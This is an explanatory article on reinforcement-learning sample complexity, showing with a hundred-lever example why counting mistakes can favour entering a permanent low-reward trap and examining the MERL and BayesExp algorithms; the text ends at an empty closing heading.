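# Traps and sample complexity: why counting mistakes can favour entering a permanent low-reward state

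## How a learning agent's mistakes are counted, and what a trap is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards in an environment it does not know beforehand. One standard measure of how quickly it learns is sample complexity, which is roughly the number of time steps at which the agent's way of acting is clearly worse than the best one available. A lower count means faster learning. Some environments also contain traps, which are states of permanently low reward that no action can leave. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) remarked in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that, for certain sets of environments, the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity should go straight to a trap.

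### Rewards, values and environments

At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy, since it uses past experience to choose the next action. Lattimore and colleagues define an environment in a general form, as a set of probabilities for the next observation and reward given the history, so the next reward may depend on anything that has happened since the first step.

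Much of the literature studies a simpler case, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the agent's current state and action. In a maze, for example, the result of a step north depends on the square where the agent stands, not on the route it took to get there.

Later rewards count for less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times its size, the third γ² times, and so on. The value of a policy π from a history h is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

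V^π(h) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | h],

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the first rewards after h. The optimal value V*(h) is the value of the best policy from h in the same environment. Because no single reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the largest possible value is 100.

Discounting also lets the agent ignore the far future. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards are too small to matter at a chosen accuracy ε. Lattimore and colleagues set it at

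d = (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(8/((1 − γ)ε)),

which ensures that the rewards beyond step d contribute at most ε/8 to any value. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 this comes to about 670 steps. They also use the name for the cruder quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

The agent does not know which environment it faces, but it knows a set of candidates, called the environment class, that includes the true one. Each candidate has its own best policy, so which policy is "optimal" depends on the true environment.

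Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, so the class contains two environments. At every step the agent guesses how the coin will land, earning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy always guesses heads in one environment and always guesses tails in the other, and at γ = 0.99 each is worth 100 in its own environment. But the agent must make its first guess before seeing the coin land. If it starts with heads and then follows the evidence, its initial value is 100 with the two-headed coin and 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 with the two-tailed one. Starting with tails swaps these values, and choosing the first guess at random gives 99.5 in both environments. No policy gets 100 in both. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) makes the general point that once the environment is unknown, it is far less clear what an "optimal"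 agent means.

### The count

The guesser in the coin example errs at most once, and afterwards does as well as anyone could. Sample complexity generalises this. Fix an accuracy ε, and let h_t be the history that the agent has reached at time step t. The agent makes a mistake at step t if

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) > ε,

with both values computed in the true environment. The total number of mistakes is

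L = Σ [V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) > ε], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …,

where the square bracket equals 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 if it does not. Since environments may behave randomly, L is a random quantity. The sample complexity of the policy, at confidence 1 − δ, is the smallest number Λ such that

P(L > Λ) < δ in every environment of the class.

Whichever member of the class is the true one, the agent will, with probability above 1 − δ, make at most Λ mistakes over its infinite run.

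In the coin example with ε = 0.5, an agent that guesses heads first and then follows the evidence makes no mistakes if the coin is two-headed. If the coin is two-tailed, the agent's value at the first step is 99 against an optimal 100, which is a mistake. The gap is zero from the second step on, so the agent's sample complexity is 1. An agent that always guesses heads has value 0 against 100 at every step with the two-tailed coin, so no finite Λ bounds its number of mistakes.

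Because the definition judges the whole future course of the policy, one wrong guess can count as many mistakes. If the coin has two heads and the policy guesses heads at every step except step 200, it loses one reward. But k steps before the error, the policy's value already falls short of the optimum by 0.99^k, which exceeds 0.5 for every k up to 68. The wrong guess therefore produces 69 mistakes, at steps 132 to 200. Lattimore and colleagues mention an alternative that would count one mistake here, because it looks only at the present action and assumes optimal behaviour afterwards. Bounds are easier to prove for this alternative.

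Every shortfall above ε counts as one mistake, whatever its size. At ε = 0.5, shortfalls of 0.6 and 100 each add 1 to the total. Shortfalls below ε add nothing, however often they recur. At ε = 2, for example, an agent that guesses wrongly once every 200 steps for ever makes no mistakes in this sense.

A finite bound also requires restricting the class of environments. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if the class contains every possible environment, then for any policy it contains one in which that policy acts badly infinitely often. Positive results therefore concern narrower classes, such as a finite list of environments or all MDPs with a given number of states and actions.

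Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), introduced the count. The term "sample complexity" comes from supervised learning, where it refers to the size of the training set a learner needs to approximate its target well. An agent in an unknown environment has no such training set. It follows one unbroken chain of experience, with no sharp line between training and testing, and has to cope with its early errors. Kakade noted that an agent without knowledge of its MDP cannot feasibly be near-optimal at every step, and proposed counting the steps at which it falls short. He called this number the sample complexity of exploration because these are, loosely, the steps on which the agent explores instead of exploiting what it has learnt.

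For finite MDPs, Kakade proved a bound on this number that does not depend on how long the agent runs. With accuracy and horizon fixed, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is the number of parameters needed to describe the MDP's transition probabilities. Kakade multiplies every value by 1 − γ so that values lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an accuracy of 0.01 on his scale corresponds to ε = 1 on the scale used above.

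A learning algorithm with a suitably small count is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines it as an algorithm whose sample complexity, with probability at least 1 − δ, stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). "Probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to ε. The paper uses the word "mistake" by analogy with an older model in which a learner makes a series of predictions and may get only a limited number wrong during a run, but for a PAC-MDP algorithm a mistake is a poor policy. The definition does not limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are.

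A polynomial bound can still be very large. R-MAX, one of the algorithms that Strehl and colleagues analyse, builds a model of the MDP from its experience and assumes that insufficiently explored parts give the maximum reward. Without logarithmic factors, its bound is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for S states and A actions. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 200 trillion. The bound describes the worst case, and Strehl and colleagues warn that such bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs people meet in practice. Later work tightened the bounds considerably; *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) reports upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

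Newer papers use "PAC" with a different count. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys work that counts N, the number of episodes an algorithm practises before it outputs a policy that is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of optimal. Kakade's count covers every step of a single endless run, with no separate practice phase.

### Traps

A trap is a state, or a set of states, that the agent cannot leave and where it receives the same low reward under every policy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives what is probably the smallest example. The agent starts in a state where action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps it there. Action b takes it to a second state, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 100 in the first state and 0 in the second. A trap can also have a small positive reward. For example,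 a reward of 0.1 at every step gives a value of 10, still far below 100.

Other papers describe traps in much the same way. In *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, a trap is a state with very low reward that the agent cannot leave, so no policy does better than any other once the agent is inside. *TW-CRL* (2025), which constructs reward functions for tasks with a definite goal, adds that trap states are typically unlabelled and give no negative reward, so the agent may get no signal that it has gone wrong.

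Kosoy uses "trap" more widely in the formal part of her paper, where an action counts as entering a trap whenever it destroys value in the long run, even if the agent can still do better or worse afterwards. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes an extreme case in which the agent's first action sends it into one of two disconnected regions, one with generally large rewards and the other with generally small ones. The low-reward region is a trap in Kosoy's wider sense, but it is not one in the narrow sense if some policies there earn more than others, because the agent's choices then still affect its reward.

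*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that work on MDPs commonly assumes there are no traps. That is a strong assumption for a spacecraft or a surgical operation, two of the applications Kosoy has in mind. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees on regret (the reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy) essentially try every possible behaviour, which is a problem when some errors are irreversible.

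How well an agent can avoid a trap depends on what it knows. A known trap has the same entrance in every environment of the class. For example, a cleaning robot may not know which rooms are dirty, but every floor plan it considers possible has the open stairwell at the end of the hall. An unknown trap has an entrance that differs between environments. Suppose we add to Kosoy's example a second environment in which actions a and b are swapped. The action that gives a reward of 1 forever in one environment then leads into the trap in the other, and before its first action the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.

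Whether a trap is known or unknown depends on the class of environments. If the class contains only the first of Kosoy's two environments, the agent knows that b is fatal and can keep taking a. Adding the second environment, its mirror image, makes the same trap unknown, although the first environment has not changed.

The definition of a mistake is the same in environments with traps as in any others. Both values in V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) are calculated from the same history h_t, which the agent has reached through its own actions. V*(h_t) is the most that any policy can still earn in expectation from h_t, even if more was possible at the first step.

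## A hundred levers and an exit: the example in which the trap wins

The example below is a small set of environments in which an agent that enters a trap has the lowest mistake count. Lattimore and colleagues did not describe such a set, and the example is an illustration rather than a case from the literature. It needs little more than arithmetic.

An agent stands in a room with 100 levers and an exit. One lever pays 1 every time the agent pulls it, and the other 99 always pay 0. Taking the exit pays 0 and leads to a place where every action pays 0 for ever. The environment class has 100 members, and in environment k the paying lever is lever k. The agent knows all of this except k, so it knows that the exit is a trap. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the accuracy ε is 0.1.

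As long as the agent stays in the room, the optimal value is 100, because the best policy pulls lever k at every step. A failed pull wastes a step but does not lower the optimal value at the next one. Once the agent has left, every policy has value 0, including the optimal one.

### Counting the mistakes

The obvious policy is to pull the levers in order and stay with the first one that gives a reward. In environment 4, the first three pulls fail and all later ones succeed. At the first step this policy has value 0.99³ × 100 = 97.03, which is 2.97 below the optimum. The gap is 1.99 at the second step, 1 at the third, and 0 from the fourth step on. Three gaps exceed 0.1, so the agent makes three mistakes.

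In environment k the same policy makes k − 1 mistakes. When the first success is still j steps away, the gap is 100(1 − 0.99^j), which is at least 1. The worst case is environment 100, where the agent makes 99 mistakes before reaching the last lever. Nothing in the example is random, so the sample complexity of the search is 99 at any confidence level 1 − δ.

Pulling the levers in a different order would not help. Any fixed order has a last lever, and in the environment where that lever gives the reward, the agent makes at least 99 failed pulls before reaching it. Before each failed pull, the agent's next reward is 0, so its value is at most 99, which counts as a mistake. An agent that never exits and does not randomise therefore makes at least 99 mistakes in its worst environment.

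An agent that exits at the first step makes one mistake there, because its value is 0 where 100 was possible. From the second step on, the optimal value and the agent's value are both 0, so it makes no more mistakes. Its sample complexity is therefore exactly 1 in every environment.

No policy can avoid mistakes in all 100 environments. It would need a value of at least 99.9 at the first step in every one, but it has seen nothing yet, so its first action must be the same in all of them. If it pulls lever 1, it receives 0 in the other 99 environments, and its value there is at most 99. Choosing the first lever at random does not help. Some lever then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being pulled first, and in the environment where that lever pays, the policy's value is at most 0.01 + 99 = 99.01. This is below 99.9, so the first step is a mistake.

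Therefore, no policy can have a sample complexity below one in this class, and the agent that goes straight into the trap has a sample complexity of exactly one.

With only two levers the result would be a tie. Searching would lead to at most one mistake, because if the first lever fails, the second must be the good one. With three or more levers, leaving at once is strictly better than any other deterministic policy. If the agent tries lever 1 and it fails, then whichever lever it tries next, some environment consistent with what it has seen gives that lever a reward of 0 too, which makes a second mistake. An agent that leaves after lever 1 fails also makes two mistakes, one at each step. With 100 levers, a policy that randomises can match the count of 1, but only by using the allowance δ. At δ = 0.05, it has to leave at the first step with a probability of at least roughly 95 per cent.

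If the agent tries the levers in random order, its mistake count in any given environment depends on when it reaches the good lever, but at δ = 0.05 the sample complexity falls only from 99 to 96.

The result also does not depend on a strict choice of ε. At ε = 10, the agent that searches in order still makes 89 mistakes in environment 100, because the gap exceeds 10 whenever the first success is 11 or more steps away. Its count falls to one only when ε is about 62.7 or more, and with ε that large, a policy can forgo more than half of the available value without making any mistakes.

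### What the two agents earn

The agent that exits earns nothing in any environment. The search earns 100 × 0.99^(k−1) in environment k, which is 100 if the first lever pays and 36.97 if the last one does. Averaged over the 100 environments with equal weight, its value is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = 63.4.

The search earns at least 36.97 in every environment and the exit always earns 0, so an agent that cares about reward has no reason to leave, whatever it believes about k. Staying isn't risky either, because the agent knows exactly where the trap is and can avoid it without giving up any reward.

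Other agents fall between these two, trying some levers and then exiting. An agent that exits after m failures makes m + 1 mistakes in every environment where the good lever is one it never tried.

| Levers tried before leaving | Mistakes in the worst environment | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 49 | 50 | 38.9 |
| never leaves | 99 | 63.4 |

Each additional lever in such a limited search adds one mistake to the worst case. It also raises the average value, by 1 for the first lever and by steadily less for later ones. Over this whole range, policies that make fewer mistakes in the worst case therefore have lower average value.

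Adding levers widens the gap in the number of mistakes. With 1,000 levers, the search makes up to 999 mistakes, while taking the exit counts as 1. The search's value in the worst environment is then only 0.004, so taking the exit loses little there, but the search's average value over all environments is still about 10.

### Why the agent should leave immediately

Entering the trap gives a low count only if the agent does it early. In environment 1, an agent might pull lever 1 and earn 1 per step until its policy takes the exit at step 1,000. This agent makes 688 mistakes because the value of its policy falls long before it loses any reward. The same effect made one wrong guess produce 69 mistakes in the coin example.

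When the exit is still m steps away, the agent will collect m more rewards of 1 and then nothing, so its value is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(m−1) = 100(1 − 0.99^m).

The optimal value is 100, which leaves a gap of 100 × 0.99^m. At the moment of leaving (m = 0) the gap is 100. One hundred steps earlier it is 36.6, although the agent is pulling the right lever and receiving the highest possible reward. The gap exceeds 0.1 as long as

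0.99^m > 0.001, or m < ln(1000)/−ln(0.99) = 687.3.

The whole numbers from 0 to 687 satisfy this, so there are 688 such steps. The loss from the exit is too distant to matter at accuracy ε only up to and including step 312.

An agent whose policy leaves at step T therefore makes at least T mistakes if T is 688 or less, and at least 688 if T is larger. This bound is lowest at T = 1, but leaving later earns more reward. The agent that leaves at once makes one mistake and has value 0, while the agent that works until step 1,000 makes 688 mistakes and has an initial value of 99.996, almost the maximum.

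Designers of learning algorithms have to allow for the same effect even where there are no traps. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* analyses a version of UCRL, an algorithm that estimates the environment from experience and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment compatible with its data. When it has gathered enough new data to revise its estimates, it first continues with the old policy for a full effective horizon. The proof treats every step of this waiting period as a possible mistake, because the coming change of policy is near enough to affect the value of what the agent will do. At other times the agent will keep its current policy for at least one more horizon, so the value of its actual behaviour is close to that policy's value.

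The alternative count is based only on the present action, so the agent that leaves at step 1,000 makes one mistake in environment 1 instead of 688. But a failed pull loses 1 unit of reward even if the agent acts optimally from the next step on, so an agent that searches still makes up to 99 mistakes, while an agent that leaves at once still makes one.

### Size of the loss or moving comparison?

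The trap wins perhaps because the count ignores the size of a shortfall and makes the comparison from the current history.

The loss due to a single action is V*(h) − Q*(h, a), where Q*(h, a) is the value of taking action a at history h and acting optimally from then on. This loss is 100 − 99 = 1 for a failed pull and 100 − 0 = 100 for the exit. Counting mistakes ignores the size of each loss, so it favours one mistake that loses 100 over 99 mistakes that lose 1 each.

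A natural repair is to add up the gaps instead of counting them. Suppose we keep the comparison from the current history but replace the count by the sum of V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) over all steps. The exit scores 100, all of it at the first step. For the search in environment 100 the gaps are 63.03 at the first step, 62.65 at the second, and so on down to 1 at the ninety-ninth. Their sum is

Σ 100(1 − 0.99^j) for j = 1 to 99, which is 9,900 − 6,239.7 = 3,660.

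The exit still has the smaller sum, 100 against 3,660 for the search. The repair works when there are few levers. With up to 14, the search has the smaller sum even in its worst environment, but with 15 its sum there is 100.6 and the exit's is smaller again.

Plain counting, which ignores the size of each mistake, puts the two agents in the right order if we change only the comparison. The best policy from the start pulls lever k for ever, so its value is 100 at every step. Suppose a step counts as a mistake whenever the agent's value is more than 0.1 below 100, even if the agent's own actions have put that value out of reach. The agent that searches still makes at most 99 mistakes, because a failed pull never reduces what it can earn later. The agent that left is 100 behind at every step, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

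An even simpler measure is the loss from the start alone, V*(h₁) − V^π(h₁), where h₁ is the empty history before the first step. The search loses 100 − 36.97 = 63.03 in its worst environment, while the exit loses 100 in every environment.

| Measure (lower is better) | Search, worst environment | Immediate exit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gaps above 0.1, from the current history | 99 | 1 |
| Sum of gaps, from the current history | 3,660 | 100 |
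| Number of gaps above 0.1, from the start | 99 | infinite |
| Loss of value from the start | 63.03 | 100 |

Entering the trap does better than searching on both measures that use the current history, and worse on both that use the start. In this example, the trap is attractive because the comparison moves with the history. Accounting for the size of mistakes does not correct this, at least when we do it by adding up the gaps V* − V^π.

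Kakade recognised this in his criterion and called it "somewhat self-referential", since the algorithm produces the path along which its own optimality is judged. His guarantee, he wrote, does not imply that the agent finds a near-optimal policy from every state. It covers only the states that the agent happens to visit. He also regarded the total reward over a run as a rather different question from the number of non-optimal steps.

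### From single losses to the loss from the start

We can also get 63.03 by adding up the losses from single actions, which shows what went wrong with the sum of 3,660. This calculation uses the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved for MDPs in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Kakade's thesis gives a version for a finite number of steps.

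The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as a sum of differences due to single actions. In Kakade's outline of the proof, an agent departs from a reference policy for one step and then returns to it, and the resulting change in value is the advantage of the action it took. Switching to another policy means departing from the reference policy at every step, so the total change is the sum of the advantages along the way, each discounted according to when it occurs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a form of credit assignment, meaning that it divides the overall difference in performance among the actions that caused it.

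Take the optimal policy as the reference and let ℓ_t = V*(h_t) − Q*(h_t, a_t) be the loss from the action a_t that the agent takes at step t. The lemma then becomes

V*(h₁) − V^π(h₁) = E[ℓ₁ + γℓ₂ + γ²ℓ₃ + …].

The proof is short. By definition, Q*(h_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV*(h_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward at step t. In expectation, therefore,

ℓ_t = V*(h_t) − r_t − γV*(h_{t+1}).

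When we multiply this by γ^(t−1) and sum over the first m steps, the −γV*(h₂) from the first step cancels the +γV*(h₂) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves V*(h₁), minus the discounted rewards of the first m steps, minus γ^m V*(h_{m+1}). The last term is at most 100 × 0.99^m, so it goes to zero as m grows, while the discounted rewards approach V^π(h₁) in expectation. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out this cancellation with values on the scale used here. The argument uses only the definition of value, so it also holds for histories in place of states.

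For the search in environment 100, ℓ_t is 1 at each of the first 99 steps and 0 afterwards. The lemma gives

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁸ = 100(1 − 0.99⁹⁹) = 63.03,

which agrees with the direct calculation. For the exit, ℓ₁ is 100 and all later losses are 0, so the total is 100. Inside the trap no action costs anything, but by then the sum already contains the full price of entering.

This qualifies the verdict on the moving comparison. Each ℓ_t compares the agent with the best it can do from its current history, and yet the discounted sum of these losses equals the loss from the start. Information about the trap is not lost when the comparison moves with the agent, provided that every loss enters once, at full size, and with its proper discount. The mistake count fails on size, since it records a loss of 100 and a loss of 1 alike. The sum of the gaps V* − V^π fails because it includes the same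 loss many times over. If we apply the lemma from step t instead of from the first step, the gap at that step is

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) = E[ℓ_t + γℓ_{t+1} + γ²ℓ_{t+2} + …].

The wasted pull at step 99 is therefore part of the gap at step 99 and at every earlier step. It adds 63.03 to the total of 3,660, although the agent loses only one reward. The immediate exit has no earlier steps, so its loss of 100 is counted once.

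Discounting to the first step also matters. Without it, the single losses of the search in environment 100 add up to 99, just below the 100 for the exit, and with 102 levers they would add up to 101. Discounting keeps the search's total below 100 however many levers there are.

Kakade and Langford use the lemma differently, taking the agent's own policy as the reference and the optimal policy as the one that departs from it. The sum then runs over the histories that the optimal policy would visit, which in environment k are those in which the agent has pulled only lever k. If the agent's policy is always to exit, then at each of these histories, pulling lever k once before leaving would earn it 1 more than leaving straight away. The advantage is therefore 1 at every step, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, the same loss as before but now spread over the rewards the agent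 has given up. Kakade and Langford conclude more generally that a policy can look good on the states it visits and still be far from optimal, if it could improve a lot on the states that a good policy would visit. After the first step, an agent that has left never reaches any of these histories, so none of them can add to its count of mistakes.

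## The MERL algorithm and its authors' verdict on the criterion

In 2013 Lattimore and colleagues presented Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. MERL is a learning algorithm for any finite class of environments, and they proved that its sample complexity is nearly the lowest possible in the worst case. In a paragraph on future work at the end of the paper, they ask whether MERL also comes close to the lowest sample complexity for each particular class. They expect the question to be subtle because in some classes, which they call unrealistic, the algorithm that minimises sample complexity should go directly to a trap. MERL will not do this, so its sample complexity in such classes will tend to be poor. They blame the criterion rather than MERL, since jumping into a trap is "clearly sub-optimal by any realistic measure".

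This verdict makes two claims, that the criterion is at fault and that MERL is not. The second depends on what MERL actually does.

### How MERL learns

MERL takes as input the N models in the environment class, one of which is the true environment, along with an accuracy ε and a confidence 1 − δ. It removes models as experience makes them implausible. At each time step, unless it is already in an exploration phase, it does the following.

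1. It takes the optimal policy of every model still on the list. These are its candidate policies.
2. For each candidate policy π, it computes the value over the next d steps in every remaining model, where d is the effective horizon. It then finds the policy and the pair of models with the largest disagreement, Δ = V^π(high) − V^π(low).
3. If Δ is greater than ε/4, it follows π for d steps. This is an exploration phase.
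4. If Δ is ε/4 or less, it exploits, which means that it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first model on the list.

Exploiting is safe because the remaining models then predict nearly the same value for every policy that could be optimal. If the true environment is still among those models, the first model's prediction is off by at most ε/4 for the truly optimal policy, and by at most ε/4 for its own optimal policy, which MERL follows. Ignoring rewards beyond the horizon adds at most ε/8, so MERL's policy is within 5ε/8 of the optimum.

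After an exploration phase, MERL compares the discounted reward R that it received with the two forecasts. The high model gets a score of (1 − γ)(V^π(high) − R), and the low model gets (1 − γ)(R − V^π(low)). Since the true value lies between the two forecasts, at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/8, and the score of that model is positive on average. For the true environment the average score is zero. MERL adds up each model's scores and removes a model once its total over n phases reaches

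√(2n · ln(n/δ₁)),

where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ. Chance alone rarely pushes a total that high, so the true environment stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ/4. MERL also keeps separate totals for disagreements of different sizes, and it runs the test only at certain values of n.

Algorithms for MDPs usually test a model more directly, by counting how often each action led from one state to another. An agent in a general environment can't do this, because the next reward may depend on the whole history, and no history occurs twice. It never gets a second sample of the same transition, but it can still compare total rewards with forecasts.

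### Why MERL never takes the exit

Whether exploring or exploiting, MERL always follows a policy that is optimal in some remaining model. If an action leads into a trap in every model, and a better action is available in every model from the current history, then no optimal policy takes the trap action, so MERL doesn't either. In the hundred-lever example, the candidate policies are "pull lever 1 for ever", "pull lever 2 for ever" and so on, and none of them uses the exit.

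This protection comes from the restriction to optimal policies. Suppose the class contains two environments. Both have a lever that always gives a reward of 1 and an exit to a place where the reward is 0 for ever in one environment and 0.5 for ever in the other. The agent already knows to pull the lever. But the value of leaving differs by almost 50 between the two environments, and an algorithm that could explore with any policy would leave to find out which value is correct. MERL never leaves, because pulling the lever is optimal in both environments.

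The argument applies only to known traps. If the trap's entrance differs between models, the optimal policy for one model can lead into the trap in another, and MERL may follow that policy.

MERL stays in the room with the levers but searches it inefficiently. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the effective horizon is 899 steps. As long as two models remain, they disagree by nearly 100 about one of the candidate policies, so MERL keeps exploring until only one model is left. Suppose that only lever 100 gives a reward and that MERL breaks ties in list order. It first pulls lever 1 for 899 steps and receives nothing. The first pull already refutes model 1, but the whole phase adds only about 1 to that model's total score. At δ = 0.05, δ₁ is about one in eight million, and the total first reaches the threshold for eliminating the model after 40 phases, or about 36,000 pulls of a useless lever. Each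 of the other 98 useless levers takes at least as long, so MERL makes more than 3.5 million mistakes, while the systematic search makes 99.

### The upper bound

Lattimore and colleagues prove that, in any class of N environments, MERL's sample complexity is at most of the order of

N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²(N/(δε(1 − γ))),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The first fraction has a simple reading. To detect an error of size ε in forecasts that range up to 1/(1 − γ), the agent needs about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) exploration phases. There are N models to test, and each phase lasts roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

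Lattimore and colleagues first limit the number of exploration phases and count every step in them as a possible mistake. They then limit the mistakes made during exploitation. MERL's current policy is near-optimal then, but an exploration phase may be close enough to lower the value of what MERL will actually do, as the coming exit did for the agent that left at step 1,000. They show that this cannot happen too often, because if an exploration phase is likely within the next horizon at many different times, many exploration phases will occur, and their number is limited. The alternative count, which depends only on the present action, would make this second part of the proof unnecessary.

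In the hundred-lever example, the leading factor N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) is 100/(0.01 × 0.000001), or 10¹⁰. The constants and logarithms in the full theorem, with δ = 0.05, raise the bound above 10²⁰, whereas taking the exit has a sample complexity of 1.

The result extends to some infinite classes. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy has at any history. If finitely many balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL tests the balls instead of single environments. The same bound holds for mistakes larger than 2ε, with N as the number of balls. MERL is theoretical in both cases, since computing the values of optimal policies can take time exponential in the horizon.

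### The lower bound

No algorithm can do much better than MERL in every class. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues describe a class of N environments, each with four states and N actions. In one of the states, the agent's action influences whether it moves to a good state or a bad one. In environment k, action k is more likely than the others to lead to the good state, by ε(1 − γ), and the other actions all have the same chance. The agent's task is like finding the one slot machine in a row that pays out very slightly more often than the rest.

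At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the advantage is one in a thousand. To detect it, an agent has to try each action about a million times, or 100 million times in total for 100 actions. A wrong choice also lowers the policy's value for about 100 steps beforehand, so the number of mistakes is on the order of 10¹⁰. In general, any algorithm's sample complexity in this class is at least on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ), which matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors. The argument draws on earlier work on slot-machine problems and on the lower bound in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, which applies to all policies.

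### Worst-case and class-by-class optimality

MERL is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. Hardly any improvement is possible among guarantees that depend only on N, ε, δ and γ and hold for all classes of N environments. An algorithm could also aim to match the best algorithm for each individual class. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether MERL or some variant of it does this.

Their own example of a doubtful case contains no traps. For the class of MDPs with a given number of states, covering the class with balls gives MERL a bound that grows exponentially with that number, although the true dependence is at most quadratic. Learning about one state rules out a large part of the class at once, and MERL's bound does not reflect this. MERL might still do far better in MDPs than its theorem guarantees, which is presumably why they thought the question worth asking.

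Classes with a known trap show that MERL's sample complexity is not always within a constant factor of the lowest possible. With L levers and an exit, the lowest possible sample complexity is 1 for every L of 2 or more. MERL never exits and does not randomise, so it makes at least L − 1 mistakes in its worst environment, and L can be arbitrarily large. Allowing a factor proportional to N would make the question almost trivial, because the best sample complexity is at least 1 in any class where some mistake is unavoidable, and MERL's general bound is already N times a quantity that, up to logarithms, does not depend on N. A variant of MERL would have the same problem unless it took the exit.

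This does not affect the worst-case results. The upper bound holds for classes with or without traps, and the hundred-lever example falls far below it. The lower bound comes from a class without traps, so the agent cannot enter one to avoid further mistakes.

But suppose we add an exit to all N environments in that class, an extra action that leads to reward 0 forever. An agent that takes this action on its first step makes only one mistake. The sample complexity therefore falls from the order of 10¹⁰ to 1, although finding the better action is as hard as before. Adding a known exit to every environment in any class makes the sample complexity at most 1, even for the class of all environments, in which no policy otherwise has a finite sample complexity.

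### BayesExp

A year later, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) presented BayesExp, a successor to MERL, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*. It starts by giving each of K environments the same probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The average of the environments, weighted by these probabilities, is called the mixture. It gives a forecast for any policy, and the Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value under the mixture.

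An agent that always follows the Bayes-optimal policy may explore too little to have a finite sample complexity. It soon learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but may not learn about the others. BayesExp therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy only when the remaining models agree closely enough. At each step it compares every model's forecast for the next d steps with that of the mixture. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. If the largest distance exceeds ε(1 − γ)/4, BayesExp spends d steps following the policy that produces that distance. It sums the squares of each model's distances and removes the model once the sum exceeds ln(4K/δ²).

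Lattimore and Hutter criticise MERL for comparing only two environments in each exploration phase and for judging models by reward alone, without using the agent's observations. BayesExp updates all models at once and uses both. Its sample complexity is at most of the order of

K/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) · ln(K/δ).

With its constants, this bound comes to about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ in the hundred-lever example, less than a hundred-thousandth of the bound for MERL.

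They also prove a stronger lower bound, of order K/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(K/δ), which leaves a gap of only one logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds. The proof uses a class of environments with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above ½ until a certain switching time, and slightly below ½ from then on. The environments differ only in the switching time. Since the safe action gives no information, the agent must test the risky one about (1/ε²) · ln(K/δ) times for each possible switching time. The factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from two further changes to the class, which make the consequences of a choice last longer and delay its effect.

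BayesExp also adapts to easier problems. Lattimore and Hutter consider slot machines with γ = 0, where only the next reward matters, and show that the number of mistakes falls with the square of the difference between the best machine and the others. If the difference is 0.4 instead of 0.05, the bound is 64 times lower. This is a step from worst-case optimality towards optimality in each class, but they state that BayesExp does not achieve the optimal sample complexity in all classes.

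BayesExp falls short in the hundred-lever class. Its candidate policies are the optimal policies of the models, as in MERL, and the Bayes-optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal policy never exits either, because staying has a positive expected reward and leaving has none. BayesExp therefore makes at least 99 mistakes in the worst environment of the class.

### How much of the blame belongs to the criterion

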